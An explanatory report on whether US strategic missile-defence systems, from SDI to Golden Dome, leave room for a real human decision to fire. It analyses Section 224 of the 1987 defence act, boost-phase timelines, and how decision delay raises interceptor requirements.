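# Human-in-the-loop requirements for strategic defence systems and the operator's independent judgment

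## What is a strategic defence system, and where does a human come into it?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a weapon system may not fire until a person approves. Such a rule is hard to apply to strategic defence, the defence of a country against long-range, chiefly nuclear, missile attack, because the missiles leave so little time for a person to decide. President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence of this kind in 1983. The US Congress nevertheless imposed a human-in-the-loop requirement in 1987, when it barred federal support for certain missile-defence command systems that could open fire without an "affirmative human decision". Whether that decision could be more than assent to a computer's advice depends on how the proposed defence would work.

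### The Strategic Defense Initiative

For most of the Cold War the United States guarded against Soviet missiles by threatening to retaliate. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit their defences to a small number of ground-based launchers. Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983), broadcast on 23 March, raised the possibility of shooting the missiles down before they arrived. Reagan asked scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". He announced a research programme, not a weapon, and warned that the task might not be finished by the end of the century. According to Lakoff and York's critical history of the project, *A Shield in Space* (1989), no specialists in defence technology or strategy had reviewed the decision beforehand.

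The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars" to its critics, and in April 1984 the Secretary of Defense chartered an organisation to run it. It spent about $30 billion over ten years. Two of its former directors, James Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, argued in 1993 that the Pentagon would have spent about as much on the same technologies anyway, and that SDI had hastened the end of the Cold War. SDI did not produce the shield, and the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* records that the United States still has no system for attacking missiles while their engines burn.

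The United States has interceptors in Alaska and California that try to hit warheads in space. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, credits them with a demonstrated ability to stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) rates their capability as low. The older ambition has returned with the Golden Dome programme. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) recounts how a presidential order of January 2025 demanded interceptors in orbit for it.

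### One missile, from launch to impact

In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), the physicist Ashton Carter followed a single imaginary Soviet missile through its flight, giving it the engines of the American MX. He wrote the paper for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions.

Steam pushes the missile out of its canister and the first stage lights. It burns for 55 seconds and lifts the missile to 22 kilometres. The second stage burns for another 55 seconds, to 82 kilometres, and the third for 60, to about 200. Together, these burns make up the boost phase, which lasts just under three minutes for this missile. The big liquid-fuelled Soviet missiles of the time took about five, and the American Physical Society gives three to five minutes for today's missiles.

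After the last stage drops away, a small vehicle called the "bus" remains, carrying ten warheads. In the post-boost phase, which lasts about another 500 seconds, the bus uses small thrusters to move onto a series of paths and releases a warhead on each, along with decoys. The warheads and decoys then coast through space in the midcourse phase. The American Physical Society, which counts the release of the warheads as part of midcourse, estimates that this phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins when the warheads meet the atmosphere at about 100 kilometres. The air slows the lighter decoys, which exposes them, but the phase lasts less than a minute.

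A defender would prefer to strike in the first of these phases. A burning booster is extremely bright in the infrared, and a decoy would have to match its heat. Boosters are also fewer than warheads and easier to destroy, and as Carter points out, a missile that loses power at any moment before burnout drops its warheads far short of their targets. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the Department of Defense's summary of the study that the engineer James Fletcher led after Reagan's speech, supposed that each future booster might release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys. Destroying a booster before it releases them could therefore give the defender an advantage of a hundred to one or more. A defender who waits must pick out the warheads from what might be hundreds of thousands of objects.

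The Fletcher study called for several layers of defence. If each of three layers lets through a tenth of what reaches it, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one missile in a thousand. This assumes that the layers fail for unrelated reasons, which is doubtful where later layers rely on information from earlier ones. The boost-phase layer was the most promising, but it would have only a few minutes to find and reach its targets, and its weapons would have to work from orbit, over the attacker's territory.

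### From sensor to shot

Battle management covers the steps between the flare of a booster and the launch of an interceptor. Its computing and communications turn sensor data into tracks, assign weapons to targets and pass on orders to fire. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) set out a hypothetical version for interceptors carried on satellites. The simplified version below marks the points where a human operator could come in.

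1. Sensing. Infrared telescopes on satellites pick up hot exhaust. In peacetime people can watch this information once computers have processed it for display; in battle it arrives too fast and in too great a volume.
2. Tracking. Computers open a file on each moving source, to separate it from the stationary background and from clouds, and match the sightings of different satellites. No person has a part in this.
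3. Classification. Computers count the launches, note where they came from and estimate the type of missile. A person could question the result here, if the timetable allowed a pause.
4. Recommendation. Computers work out which interceptors can reach which boosters, and propose, for example, that interceptors 7888 and 7930 attack booster 754. A person could in principle choose among plans.
5. Approval. Somebody with authority releases the weapons, or the computers apply an authorisation that somebody gave in advance.
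6. Firing. The interceptor leaves its tube and steers towards the target on updated tracks. A person could still order a halt to further launches.

The last few steps do not strictly follow the order of the list. In the Office of Technology Assessment's scheme, authority to fire comes before interceptors are paired with targets, so the operator would be approving the battle as a whole rather than each shot. Nobody could approve each interceptor individually when hundreds or thousands had to be released within minutes.

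In the 1980s, designers were considering having people move the system from peacetime status to alert, release the weapons, switch the computers to a back-up algorithm if the first one seemed to be failing, and choose among prepared tactics for the terminal phase after seeing how the earlier phases had gone. The Office of Technology Assessment was sceptical about most of these roles. Continual intervention in the release of weapons would probably harm performance unacceptably. An operator would notice only gross malfunctions, such as interceptors flying in obviously wrong directions, and existing systems rarely relied on operators to step in because people could not interpret the situation in time. Choosing terminal tactics was more feasible because 20 or 30 minutes would have passed, but the first interceptors would have been launched long before then.

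The move to alert looks like the most promising point for human involvement. It could take minutes or hours, and the people making it could use information from both inside and outside the defence system. Once the battle began, the computers would have only the system's own sensors. But the designers could not count on this opportunity either, because an attack might come without warning or people might ignore the warning. The system would therefore need some way to go from peace to battle in seconds.

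### In, on and out of the loop

Three standard terms describe the human's role. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot fire until a person approves. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, an officer might have to authorise a particle-beam weapon's first use in the battle during midcourse. A human is *on the loop* if the system can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, reacts to incoming threats automatically at its highest level of alert. A sailor who follows the display and can call off the engagement is on the loop, though for some threats Aegis must react within 15 seconds. A human is *out of the loop* if the system fires with nobody in a position to approve or stop it. In the Office's example, the software is written so that if three or more missiles go up within a minute, the computers order the launch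 of interceptors when they detect a fourth.

Even in that last example, people made a decision when they wrote the rule and somebody with authority accepted it, but they did not consider the particular event that triggers it. Similarly, an officer who puts an automatic system on alert at noon does so without knowing about the missile that will be launched at one o'clock. Much of the argument about human control is over whether a general decision made in advance is good enough, and the three labels do not settle it.

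### Two ways to be wrong

A person or machine deciding whether something is an attack can raise a false alarm over something harmless or miss a real attack. Either error could be disastrous. A missed attack may destroy a city. A false alarm could lead to interceptors being fired by mistake, and the American Physical Society notes that this could have very serious consequences, because interceptors meant for a North Korean missile would have to fly over Chinese territory.

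Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed launches, and vice versa, as a simple detection rule from the Office of Technology Assessment shows. A sensor sweeps across the Soviet Union and records every source of radiation brighter than some threshold. If a source appears in the same region on three consecutive sweeps, the computer flags a launch. Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmless source passes the threshold on one sweep in a hundred and a real booster on nine in ten, and that the sweeps are independent. If a single detection were enough, the computer would wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless sources and miss 10 per cent of boosters. With three detections required in a row, the false alarms fall to 0.01³, or one in a million, but the chance of missing the booster on those three sweeps rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Further sweeps might catch it, but they would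 take time. Raising the brightness threshold would also reduce false alarms and miss more boosters, while lowering it would do the reverse. Under the four-missile rule, the system would not respond to a stray test launch, but it would also not fire at a lone attacking missile.

Only better evidence can reduce both errors together, and more of the same evidence may not be better. A patch of bright cloud that causes a false reading on one sweep is quite likely to cause another on the next, in which case the one-in-a-million figure is far too optimistic. A source of information that does not fail on the same occasions would help. In midcourse there is time to look again, and the Department of Defense could accept many false alarms because tracking a decoy mostly just wastes effort. Boost-phase defence does not allow the same time or tolerance for false alarms.

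### Would the computers decide alone?

Critics of SDI concluded from this that computers would make the decision by themselves, and analyses written for Congress offered some support. Carter thought the defence would probably have to activate itself, "since there would be no more than a minute for human decision". Four years later the Office of Technology Assessment judged that a missile defence, once on alert, would operate "almost completely automatically". It saw no technical barrier to this, but little experience with any comparable machine. The Department of Defense expected the software to run to about ten million lines, and Carter observed that nobody could test the whole system under realistic wartime conditions before it had to work.

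The Fletcher study's design kept people involved by having the system send its data to outside authorities, who would set the alert level and act on the release of weapons. But the study did not explain how they would do so within a three-minute boost phase, and the problem has persisted since SDI ended. In the critical assessment *Golden Dome*, Lamb (2026), the physicist who chaired the American Physical Society's study, warns that shortening the decision to tens of seconds would require significant automation and raise the risk of serious mistakes in a crisis.

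Whether the machine fires without a human decision is a separate question from whether a human who does decide can judge if the machine is right. A law can require an operator to press a button, but it is less clear that a law can give the operator any grounds for pressing it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman argued in 1988 that an operator with no information except the computer's would be its captive.

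## What did Congress require in 1987, and is it still law?

Section 224 of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), Public Law 100-180, requires a human decision in a single sentence. Reagan signed the act on 4 December 1987. The section is headed "SDI architecture to require human decision making", but the sentence is narrower than the heading. It requires someone to decide but does not require that person to know anything. As far as the notes to the US Code show, it was still in force at the end of 2024.

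### The sentence, clause by clause

The prohibition applies to any "agency of the Federal Government". That includes the Department of Defense and other agencies such as the Department of Energy, whose laboratories worked on SDI weapons. It does not cover a company spending its own money. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit*, Ford Aerospace was using its own money in 1988 to build a prototype battle-management centre in Colorado, in the hope of future contracts. The section would apply once an agency paid for such a centre or helped with it.

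Agencies may not "plan for, fund, or otherwise support the development of" the forbidden systems, so the ban applies as early as studies and designs. But it covers only development, and the sentence contains no rules for how an officer should operate a system that already exists. Congress may have assumed that banning development would also prevent misuse.

Agencies may not develop certain "command and control systems for strategic defense". These are the computers and communications that turn a warning into an order to fire, as distinct from the interceptors and sensors. The section does not define strategic defence. The term ordinarily excludes weapons that protect ships or troops from nearby threats, so the rule does not cover the automatic mode of the Navy's Aegis system.

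The section is also limited by phase of flight. It covers defence "in the boost or post-boost phase against ballistic missile threats", but not midcourse or terminal defence. It therefore does not apply to the American interceptors in Alaska and California, which attack warheads in midcourse. Congress required a human decision in the phases when a person would have the least time to make one, but not during the 20 or 30 minutes of midcourse flight, when a person would have time to think. This choice fits the critics' complaint about computers taking over, which was mainly about the boost phase. The Monitor's summary, that humans must initiate the firing of "any strategic defensive system", is too broad.

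Within those phases, the law forbids a command system that "would permit" the defences to "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire" without a human decision. The word "permit" refers to what the system could do, whatever its owners intend. A design with an automatic mode kept locked except in emergencies would therefore be forbidden, as would the Office of Technology Assessment's four-missile rule. Sensing, tracking, classification and recommendation can all be automatic, because none of them directs fire. The move from peacetime status to alert can also be automatic, provided that alert does not itself release the weapons.

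The section ends with an exception for "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but defines neither "affirmative" nor "appropriate". "Affirmative" does at least exclude silence. If a system announces that it will fire in ten seconds unless somebody objects, and nobody objects, no one has made an affirmative decision. The section therefore requires a human in the loop rather than on the loop.

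"Appropriate level of authority" is much looser and could mean the President, a general or a major at a console. Pentagon officials told the Monitor that when tension was high the President might let the system's military commander start the defences, while in peacetime politicians might have to give the go-ahead. SDI researchers were not sure how the politicians would do so. Such predelegation fits the text because a person still decides, whereas handing the same authority to a computer would not.

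### What the sentence leaves out

On its face, section 224 would allow a command post with just one lamp and one key. Computers light the lamp when their analysis indicates that an attack has begun, and an officer of suitable rank, under orders to turn the key whenever the lamp comes on, turns it. The section sets no minimum time for the decision and does not require training. It also does not require that the officer see the sensor data or any evidence from outside the system, or that the officer be free to refuse.

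Section 224 requires a human "decision" but gives an agency no standard for telling a considered approval from a reflex. An engineer could therefore cite the key as evidence of compliance, even if the operator turns it only when the lamp signals, and no clause prohibits the lamp. The word "decision" could be read more strictly as a choice made for reasons, which has some support, since Congress could have required only a physical act. But the law commonly treats a signature as a decision whether or not the signer has read the document.

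The section's requirement of an affirmative human decision can be met without evidence of a launch. In 1982 High Frontier, a private group that campaigned for missile defence, proposed a shield similar to the Pentagon's later first-phase plans. According to the Monitor, the plan called for firing interceptors from orbit before the Soviet missiles had left the ground. A commander who gave that order would have made an affirmative human decision before there was any launch to detect.

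Congress did consider independent judgment elsewhere in the same act. Section 227 authorised a new research centre to give the SDI programme "independent and objective technical support". No Pentagon official could veto the hiring of the centre's staff, and people who had worked in the SDI organisation within the previous two years could not join. At least 5 per cent of the centre's funds had to go to research under its own chief executive's direction. Congress evidently understood that a programme needs advice from people who do not depend on it, but it made no comparable provision for the person who would have to judge the programme's computers during an attack.

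Section 224 also has no enforcement mechanism of its own. It requires no certificate, report or test, whereas section 223, which restricted the transfer of SDI technology to the Soviet Union, required the President to certify an exception to Congress 15 days in advance. An agency decides for itself whether its design complies with section 224, and outsiders may never see the design.

### The "people that launch" amendment

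The provision came out of a year of close fights over SDI. On 12 May 1987 the House voted 219 to 199 to cut the programme's authorisation for fiscal 1988 to $3.1 billion (Voteview roll-call record, *100th Congress > House > Vote 105*). That month Senate Republicans filibustered their chamber's version of the bill because of its limits on SDI. Reagan threatened to veto any bill that "undermines our national defense", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate GOP Filibuster Blocks 'Star Wars' Curbs*.

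The fights resumed in September. On the 17th the Senate voted 58 to 38 to keep the bill's restrictions on testing space-based anti-missile systems (Voteview, *Key Vote 100th Congress > Senate > Vote 248*). Five days later senators split 50 to 50 over killing an amendment to cut SDI's authorisation to $3.7 billion, and Voteview shows Vice President George Bush casting the deciding vote to kill it.

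The human-decision amendment drew less attention. The Monitor calls it "little-noticed" and reports that congressional aides called it the "PTL" amendment, for "people that launch". It presents the amendment as a response to critics who said computers would run the defence by themselves.

Dale Bumpers, a Democratic senator from Arkansas, is the most likely person to have proposed it, though this is less certain. The Congressional Record's *Space Policy* index for 1987 lists a letter from Bumpers and a letter from James Abrahamson, the general who directed SDI, on the same page of the proceedings for 18 September, during the Senate's debate on the bill. This suggests that Bumpers had asked Abrahamson about the idea and put the answer on the record, but he could have been asking about an amendment that somebody else had written.

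The Monitor quotes a letter from Abrahamson to Bumpers, probably the one printed that day. Abrahamson wrote that the amendment did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans: "Man will make the final engagement decision." He added that the loss of performance in the boost phase would be minimal if this decision came between 40 and 100 seconds after the Soviet launch.

Abrahamson was in a position to know the plans, but he gave this assurance before the system had been designed, when there was little to know. Dale Seastrom, who managed SDI work at Ford Aerospace, told the Monitor that he knew of almost no work on how people would control the system. Colonel Richard Paul, an Air Force official responsible for advanced technology, called human control "a tough problem". Defence officials promised that a human would choose whether to push the button, but they also conceded that they did not yet know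 how much power people would have over the system.

If the amendment required no change to the Pentagon's plans, it did not require much, because those plans were little more than an intention to have someone give approval. That may be why the amendment caused so little trouble in a year when senators were fighting over nearly everything else about SDI.

### Is one order enough?

Suppose a commander turns a key once, allowing two thousand orbiting interceptors to fire, and computers select every target from then on. Has a human decision initiated the fire, or has it only switched on a machine that will initiate it?

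The section's wording gives good grounds for thinking that the single order is enough. It restricts systems that let the defences "initiate" fire without a human decision, and "initiate" means begin. On this reading, once a person has begun the battle, each later shot continues it. The section also refers to "such strategic defenses" collectively and never mentions individual weapons or targets.

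Expectations in 1987 also support this reading. The Pentagon's timetable allowed for one decision, to switch the space shield "on". The Monitor also describes a battle management report prepared for the SDI organisation by the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. According to that report, a team of officers could not possibly run numerous aspects of the battle, and although people would make some choices of weapon in the first version of the system, computers would eventually take over those choices. Abrahamson saw no conflict between the amendment and these plans, which would be hard to explain if the amendment had required somebody to approve each interceptor.

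Congress also probably did not mean to outlaw boost-phase defence indirectly, since it restricted SDI openly when it wanted to. In the sections that follow 224, it put conditions on developing and testing anti-missile systems and prohibited their deployment "unless authorized by law".

The argument that the section requires more than switching the system on rests partly on the word "directing". To direct fire is to send it at something. A commander who enables the constellation before any missile has launched has not directed fire at anything, because the computer does that when a booster appears. Someone switches on every automatic weapon, so if switching on were enough, the section would permit nearly every machine Congress could have feared, including the one that fires by itself at the fourth launch. That reading is probably wrong, because it leaves the law with almost nothing to forbid.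 Abrahamson's phrase "final engagement decision" also seems to mean a decision about a particular attack.

Specifying when the commander gives the order resolves most of the disagreement. A commander might, at noon on Monday in a tense week, authorize the computers to attack whatever they classify as a hostile missile until further notice. If they open fire on Wednesday, no human has decided that Wednesday's event is an attack. If the commander instead orders the release of every interceptor at once, 60 seconds after the sensors report a mass launch, a person has decided to fire on this occasion, even though the computers pick the targets. Abrahamson's window of 40 to 100 seconds after launch only makes sense for the second kind of order.

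The better reading, then, is that one order is enough for one attack if a person gives it in response to that attack. This fits the verb "initiate", gives "affirmative" a meaning of its own, and agrees with what the SDI director told the Senate. But the text does not require this reading, and a Pentagon lawyer could defend Monday's standing order by correctly pointing out that section 224 sets no limit on how far ahead a person may decide.

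Section 224 also does not define when one attack ends. If the commander releases the weapons against ten missiles from one country and another country launches an eleventh five minutes later, the first order may or may not cover it. If it does, the weapons could be used against the second country's missile without a new order. A careful designer would make the release expire or limit it to a region, but section 224 requires neither.

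The stricter rule, requiring approval of each interceptor, would not necessarily produce better judgment. An officer who had to approve a thousand interceptors in a minute would have six hundredths of a second for each, which is too short to exercise judgment. A single release leaves time for one real question, whether this is an attack at all. Its weakness is that everything depends on the answer, and the section provides no means for the officer to reach one.

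### Is section 224 still law?

Section 224 has no expiry date, so it remains in force unless Congress repeals it. Congress did set time limits elsewhere in the same act. It cut off federal money for the new research centre five years after the first contract, and its ban on certain anti-satellite tests applied only before 1 October 1988. SDI ended long ago, but section 224 does not depend on it. The name appears only in the heading, and the operative words refer to strategic defence in general.

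Congress has also changed the two sections just before section 224. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had broken up, it rewrote section 223 to refer to Russia and the other successor states. In January 2011 it repealed section 222, which had prohibited certain contracts with foreign entities. A statute compilation that the Government Publishing Office dated 6 February 2025 marks that repeal and then prints section 224 in full. The compilation is unofficial, but it is decent evidence that its editors knew of no repeal of section 224.

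The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* is more confusing. The Code arranges federal law by subject, and its editors attach related provisions to its sections as notes. Section 224 was a note under section 2431, which Congress has since renumbered as section 4205. The note no longer gives the text of section 224, only a description in the past tense, which makes the ban sound finished: it "prohibited the Federal Government from funding or otherwise supporting" the systems in question.

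The note is only an editor's summary. A provision in a note has the same legal force as one in a numbered section, but the binding text is the one Congress enacted, which is in the Statutes at Large, the official record of each act. Editors can therefore shorten a note without changing the law. This summary, however, omits the words "plan for", so anyone who relied on it would think that an agency could plan an automatic system as long as it did not pay for one.

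When Congress has repealed a provision, the notes cite the repealing act. Section 1649 of Public Law 118-159, the defence act of December 2024, repealed at least eleven older missile-defence provisions. For eight of them, the notes also cite a new section of the Code, which suggests that Congress was mostly reorganising the rules. The note on the 1987 provision lists no repeal or new location.

The notes list a "§ 224" among the provisions repealed in 2024, which anyone searching by number could mistake for the 1987 provision. That section belonged to a 2002 act, required the Missile Defense Agency to give Congress the results of flight tests, and was unrelated to human decisions.

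In 2017 Congress ordered the Missile Defense Agency to develop, if money was available, a layer of interceptors in space "capable of providing boost-phase defense". Section 224, the 1987 rule, covers exactly this kind of defence. The 2017 provision does not specify who releases the interceptors, so the agency could obey both laws by giving the layer a command system that waits for a person. Courts are reluctant to find that a later statute has silently repealed an earlier one when an agency can obey both, which weakens any argument that the 2017 provision displaced section 224.

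The notes cover legislation only up to December 2024, so a later defence act could have repealed section 224. Such a repeal would have to be express or rest on a conflict with the section, and the 2017 order creates no such conflict. Unless it has been repealed, section 224 still binds any agency that develops a command system for boost-phase defence, and it requires no more than it did in 1987.

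## What would the human decide, and in how many seconds?

Under the Pentagon's plans of early 1988, people would set the alert level, choose priorities and release the weapons, while computers would pick the targets. To stop missiles in their boost phase, people would have to release the weapons within half a minute of the first sign of an attack. Each further second of delay would let some missiles get out of reach or force the Pentagon to buy more interceptors.

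### Who would do what

In January 1988, a month after Reagan signed section 224 into law, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization issued its *Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense System Architecture*. In it, the organisation promised "positive man-in-the-loop command and control" from centres in the United States. A commander in chief for strategic defence would run the system under the President and the Secretary of Defense. In the first phase of deployment, this commander would have orbiting interceptors for the boost and post-boost phases and ground-based interceptors for late midcourse.

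If missiles were launched, warning satellites would alert the command centre, where the commander would judge the threat. The satellites would continue to send details such as the number of missiles, their type and their launch points. They would also send tracks directly to "battle managers", computers aboard the satellites that carried the interceptors. The battle managers would select targets according to the kind of attack and the operating mode in force. The commander would therefore decide whether to release the weapons, but not which targets they would attack.

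People had more to do during the midcourse phase. Military and political authorities could decide, for example, whether to use a limited stock of midcourse interceptors mainly to blunt strikes on military forces or to limit damage more generally. Such choices fit the "semi-automatic" first system that The Christian Science Monitor described, though computers were to take them over later.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon, held a workshop on the subject for the SDI organisation in November 1987. *Innovative Science and Technology (IST) in Support of SDI BM/C3* (Balko, Albini and colleagues, 1988), an account of the workshop, distinguishes four human roles. The President and the Secretary of Defense would choose the response and set the rules of engagement. A commander would release particular weapons and settle the broad strategy. Others would watch the battle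 and override the computers if events went beyond what the designers had planned for. Trained operators might also help to tell warheads from decoys in midcourse, where they would have 15 minutes or more.

Nobody knew how well people could do these jobs. Balko and colleagues found the operator's role "inadequately explored", partly because engineers had no model of human performance that they could combine with their models of the machinery. Their own study assumed that a global conflict had begun and that the defence had detected the launches, so it did not examine the hardest question, which was how a commander would recognise a false alarm.

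### Brilliant Pebbles

A later SDI design, Brilliant Pebbles, left people even less to do during the battle. The 1988 plan put several interceptors on each carrier satellite and relied on separate warning satellites to find the boosters. In Brilliant Pebbles, as Stein and colleagues describe it, each interceptor would orbit in its own "life jacket", a housing that supplied power, protection and information. Its sensors would detect launches, so it would not need separate satellites to point it at a target. The first phase was to include 4,600 Pebbles, but the programme ended in 1993.

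A commander would still have had to release the Pebbles, but each would then have found and chased a booster on its own. This autonomy would have made the defence harder to paralyse, since destroying the command centre after the release would not have stopped the interceptors. Mistakes would also have been harder to undo. A commander who noticed an error ten seconds after the release would have had to get a recall order to thousands of separate spacecraft, some already on their way.

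Section 224 probably allows a single order of this kind in response to an attack, so almost everything depends on how long the person giving it has to decide.

### The 28-second window

The Monitor obtained the answer from an SDI timeline, which runs as follows when combined with the newspaper's figures for the length of the boost phase and the flight of the interceptors:

- 0 seconds: the attacking missiles begin to rise from their silos.
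- About 30 seconds: American sensors register the attack.
- About 58 seconds: the interceptors leave their satellites.
- About 180 seconds or later: the first interceptors reach their targets, after a flight of at least two minutes.
- 300 seconds at most: the boost phase ends.

The commander therefore had 28 seconds, from 30 to 58, in which to switch on the shield.

Cloud accounts for much of the delay before detection. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, compare later studies that assume the worst cloud cover, which hides a missile from satellites until it has climbed to about 7 kilometres. Most put detection at about 45 seconds for liquid-fuel missiles and 30 seconds for solid-fuel missiles, which accelerate faster. Many of the Soviet missiles of 1988 burned liquid fuel, so the SDI timeline may have been optimistic. Detection at 45 seconds would have reduced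 the window to 13 seconds.

The commander also could not have spent all 28 seconds thinking. Computers had to turn the first flashes into tracks, somebody had to read the display, and the order had to travel back up to the satellites. The American Physical Society estimates that modern sensors need 15 to 20 seconds after detection to work out a missile's course well enough to aim an interceptor. If the SDI computers had needed as long, 8 to 13 seconds would have remained. The commander could have begun thinking earlier, but a rocket's course is some of the best evidence of whether it is heading for an American city or carrying a satellite into orbit.

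The Society uses "decision time" to mean only the time left after that first estimate of the course. People could use it to check whether the object is a long-range missile, some other missile or a spoof. They could also resolve doubts about whether the defence is working properly, and identify the missile and its path more exactly. A commander could probably do little of this in 8 seconds beyond reading the results the computers had already produced.

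The size of the attack would have made some difference to the commander. Hundreds of launches from known silo fields would have been hard to mistake for a test. If the Soviet Union had spread them over several minutes, a slow decision would have missed the first boosters but not the later ones. A single missile would have been easier to mistake for a test, and a slow decision would have missed it.

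### Abrahamson's 40 to 100 seconds

General Abrahamson assured Senator Bumpers that a decision 40 to 100 seconds after launch would reduce performance only slightly, which seems to allow the commander much longer.

Part of the discrepancy disappears when both figures are measured from the same moment. The 28 seconds start at detection, whereas Abrahamson counted from launch. If detection comes 30 seconds after launch, a decision between 40 and 100 seconds after launch gives the commander 10 to 70 seconds to decide. The planned release, at 58 seconds after launch, falls within the 40-to-100-second range.

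The figures also measure different things. The timeline gives the moment planners wanted the interceptors to leave, while Abrahamson estimated how late the decision could come without doing much harm. Both could be right if the plan had 42 seconds of slack, the difference between 58 and 100. Whether it did depends on how fast an interceptor loses reach while it waits.

### What delay costs in interceptors

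An interceptor's reach is its average speed multiplied by the time it has to fly. Suppose it averages 4 kilometres per second and must hit the missile before its boost phase ends, 180 seconds after launch. With a release time of 30 seconds, the interceptor can fly for 150 seconds and cover 600 kilometres. A release time of 60 seconds reduces that to 120 seconds and 480 kilometres.

This loss is expensive because satellites in low orbit cannot hover over an enemy's silos. They circle the Earth as it turns beneath them, and at any moment most of them are too far away to help. To keep one interceptor within reach of the silos at all times, the defender has to spread interceptors over the whole band of the globe that their orbits cover. Each one guards a circle whose radius is its reach, R. If the band has an area A, the number of interceptors needed for each attacking missile is roughly

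N = A / πR²

The number of interceptors needed is therefore inversely proportional to the square of their reach. Half a minute of deliberation cuts the reach from 600 to 480 kilometres, so the defender needs (600/480)², or 1.56, times as many interceptors. Stein and colleagues use essentially this method. For a defence that extends as far north as North Korea's northern border, the area A is about 347 million square kilometres, so the defender needs about 307 interceptors in orbit per missile for the earlier release and 480 for a release half a minute later.

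Each second of delay also raises the number of interceptors needed by more than the one before. One more second of waiting adds about 1.3 per cent with 150 seconds of flight time left, and about 3.4 per cent with 60 seconds left.

The formula is simplified in several ways, most of which favour the defence. It assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly, that every interceptor works, and that one is enough for each missile. It also assumes that they are evenly spread, and it ignores differences in height. Finally, it allows interception up to the last moment of the boost phase, although a missile may not need its full burn to reach a city. In the talk *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), the physicist Lamb gives the example of a missile from the nearest Russian base, which could hit Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. A typical solid-fuelled missile can burn for about 170 seconds.

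Even this rough formula casts doubt on Abrahamson's upper figure. For a slow booster that burns for 300 seconds, delaying the release from 58 to 100 seconds cuts the interceptor's flight time from 242 seconds to 200, so the defender needs 46 per cent more interceptors. The increase is 133 per cent for a booster that burns for 180 seconds, and a booster that burns for 100 seconds would have burned out by the time of release.

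The claim looks more plausible if the defence also counts hits on the bus after the engines have stopped. Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who proposed a constellation of Brilliant Pebbles in 1990, allowed about 600 seconds for the SS-18, a heavy Soviet missile, to finish releasing its warheads. On that assumption the same delay adds only about 18 per cent. But an interceptor that arrives near the end of those 600 seconds is too late to stop most of the warheads, and Abrahamson was writing about the boost phase. Lasers would have made the delay matter much less, because their beams travel at the speed of light, but the first system was to use interceptors. A large surplus of interceptors could also have made up for the delay. Abrahamson's figure is therefore believable near 40 or 60 seconds, and doubtful near 100 unless the Soviet missiles were slow and the constellation had many spare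 interceptors.

### What recent calculations show

More detailed calculations from 2025 and 2026 confirm that allowing time for deliberation makes interception considerably harder. The table shows the effect of adding 30 seconds to the release time for interceptors with a top speed of 4 kilometres per second. The Hwasong-15 is a liquid-fuel North Korean missile, and the Hwasong-18 is a solid-fuel one.

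| Study | Attack | Release time (seconds) | Interceptors in orbit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society | 1 Hwasong-15 | 65 → 95 | 400 → 500 | 25% |
| American Physical Society | 4 Hwasong-15s | 65 → 95 | 1,600 → 2,200 | 38% |
| American Physical Society | 1 Hwasong-18 | 45 → 75 | 1,600 → 3,600 | 125% |
| American Physical Society | 10 Hwasong-18s | 45 → 75 | 16,000 → 36,000 | 125% |
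| Stein and colleagues | 4 North Korean missiles burning for 100 seconds | 15 → 45 | 3,830 → 9,141 | 139% |
| Stein and colleagues | 110 Chinese missiles burning for 190 seconds | 15 → 45 | 22,985 → 33,007 | 44% |

The same half-minute matters far more against fast missiles. In the American Physical Society's model, an interceptor must hit a Hwasong-18 within 165 seconds of launch, so 30 seconds of decision time cuts its flight from 120 seconds to 90. The simple formula gives an increase of 78 per cent, but the Society's figure is higher, mainly because real interceptors take time to pick up speed. At the acceleration the Society assumes, ten times that of gravity, an interceptor needs about 41 seconds to reach 4 kilometres per second and travels about 80 kilometres less than it would if it reached that speed instantly. Subtracting those 80 kilometres from the reach at each flight time raises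 the predicted increase to about 105 per cent. Stein and colleagues assume instant acceleration, and their North Korean figures follow the inverse square almost exactly.

The two studies measure time differently, which makes the release times easy to misread. The figures in the "Decision Time" column of Stein and colleagues' tables run from the launch of the missile and include detection, tracking and communication. The American Physical Society thinks that a defence could not fire at a solid-fuelled missile until about 45 seconds after launch, even if no time were spent on the decision. On that view, the longest release time that Stein and colleagues consider leaves a person no time to decide. Their shortest, 15 seconds, would come before a satellite had detected the missile through heavy cloud. They accept that it would leave "functionally no decision time", but include it to allow for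 a technological breakthrough and because a Congressional Budget Office estimate of May 2026 appears to rest on something similar.

In the talk on Golden Dome, Lamb says the defence would usually need at least 30 seconds after the earliest possible firing time to establish that the rocket is a long-range missile on an attacking course. With 30 seconds of decision time, Lamb estimates that the defence would need 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuelled missile and 40,000 for ten, slightly above the Society's figures.

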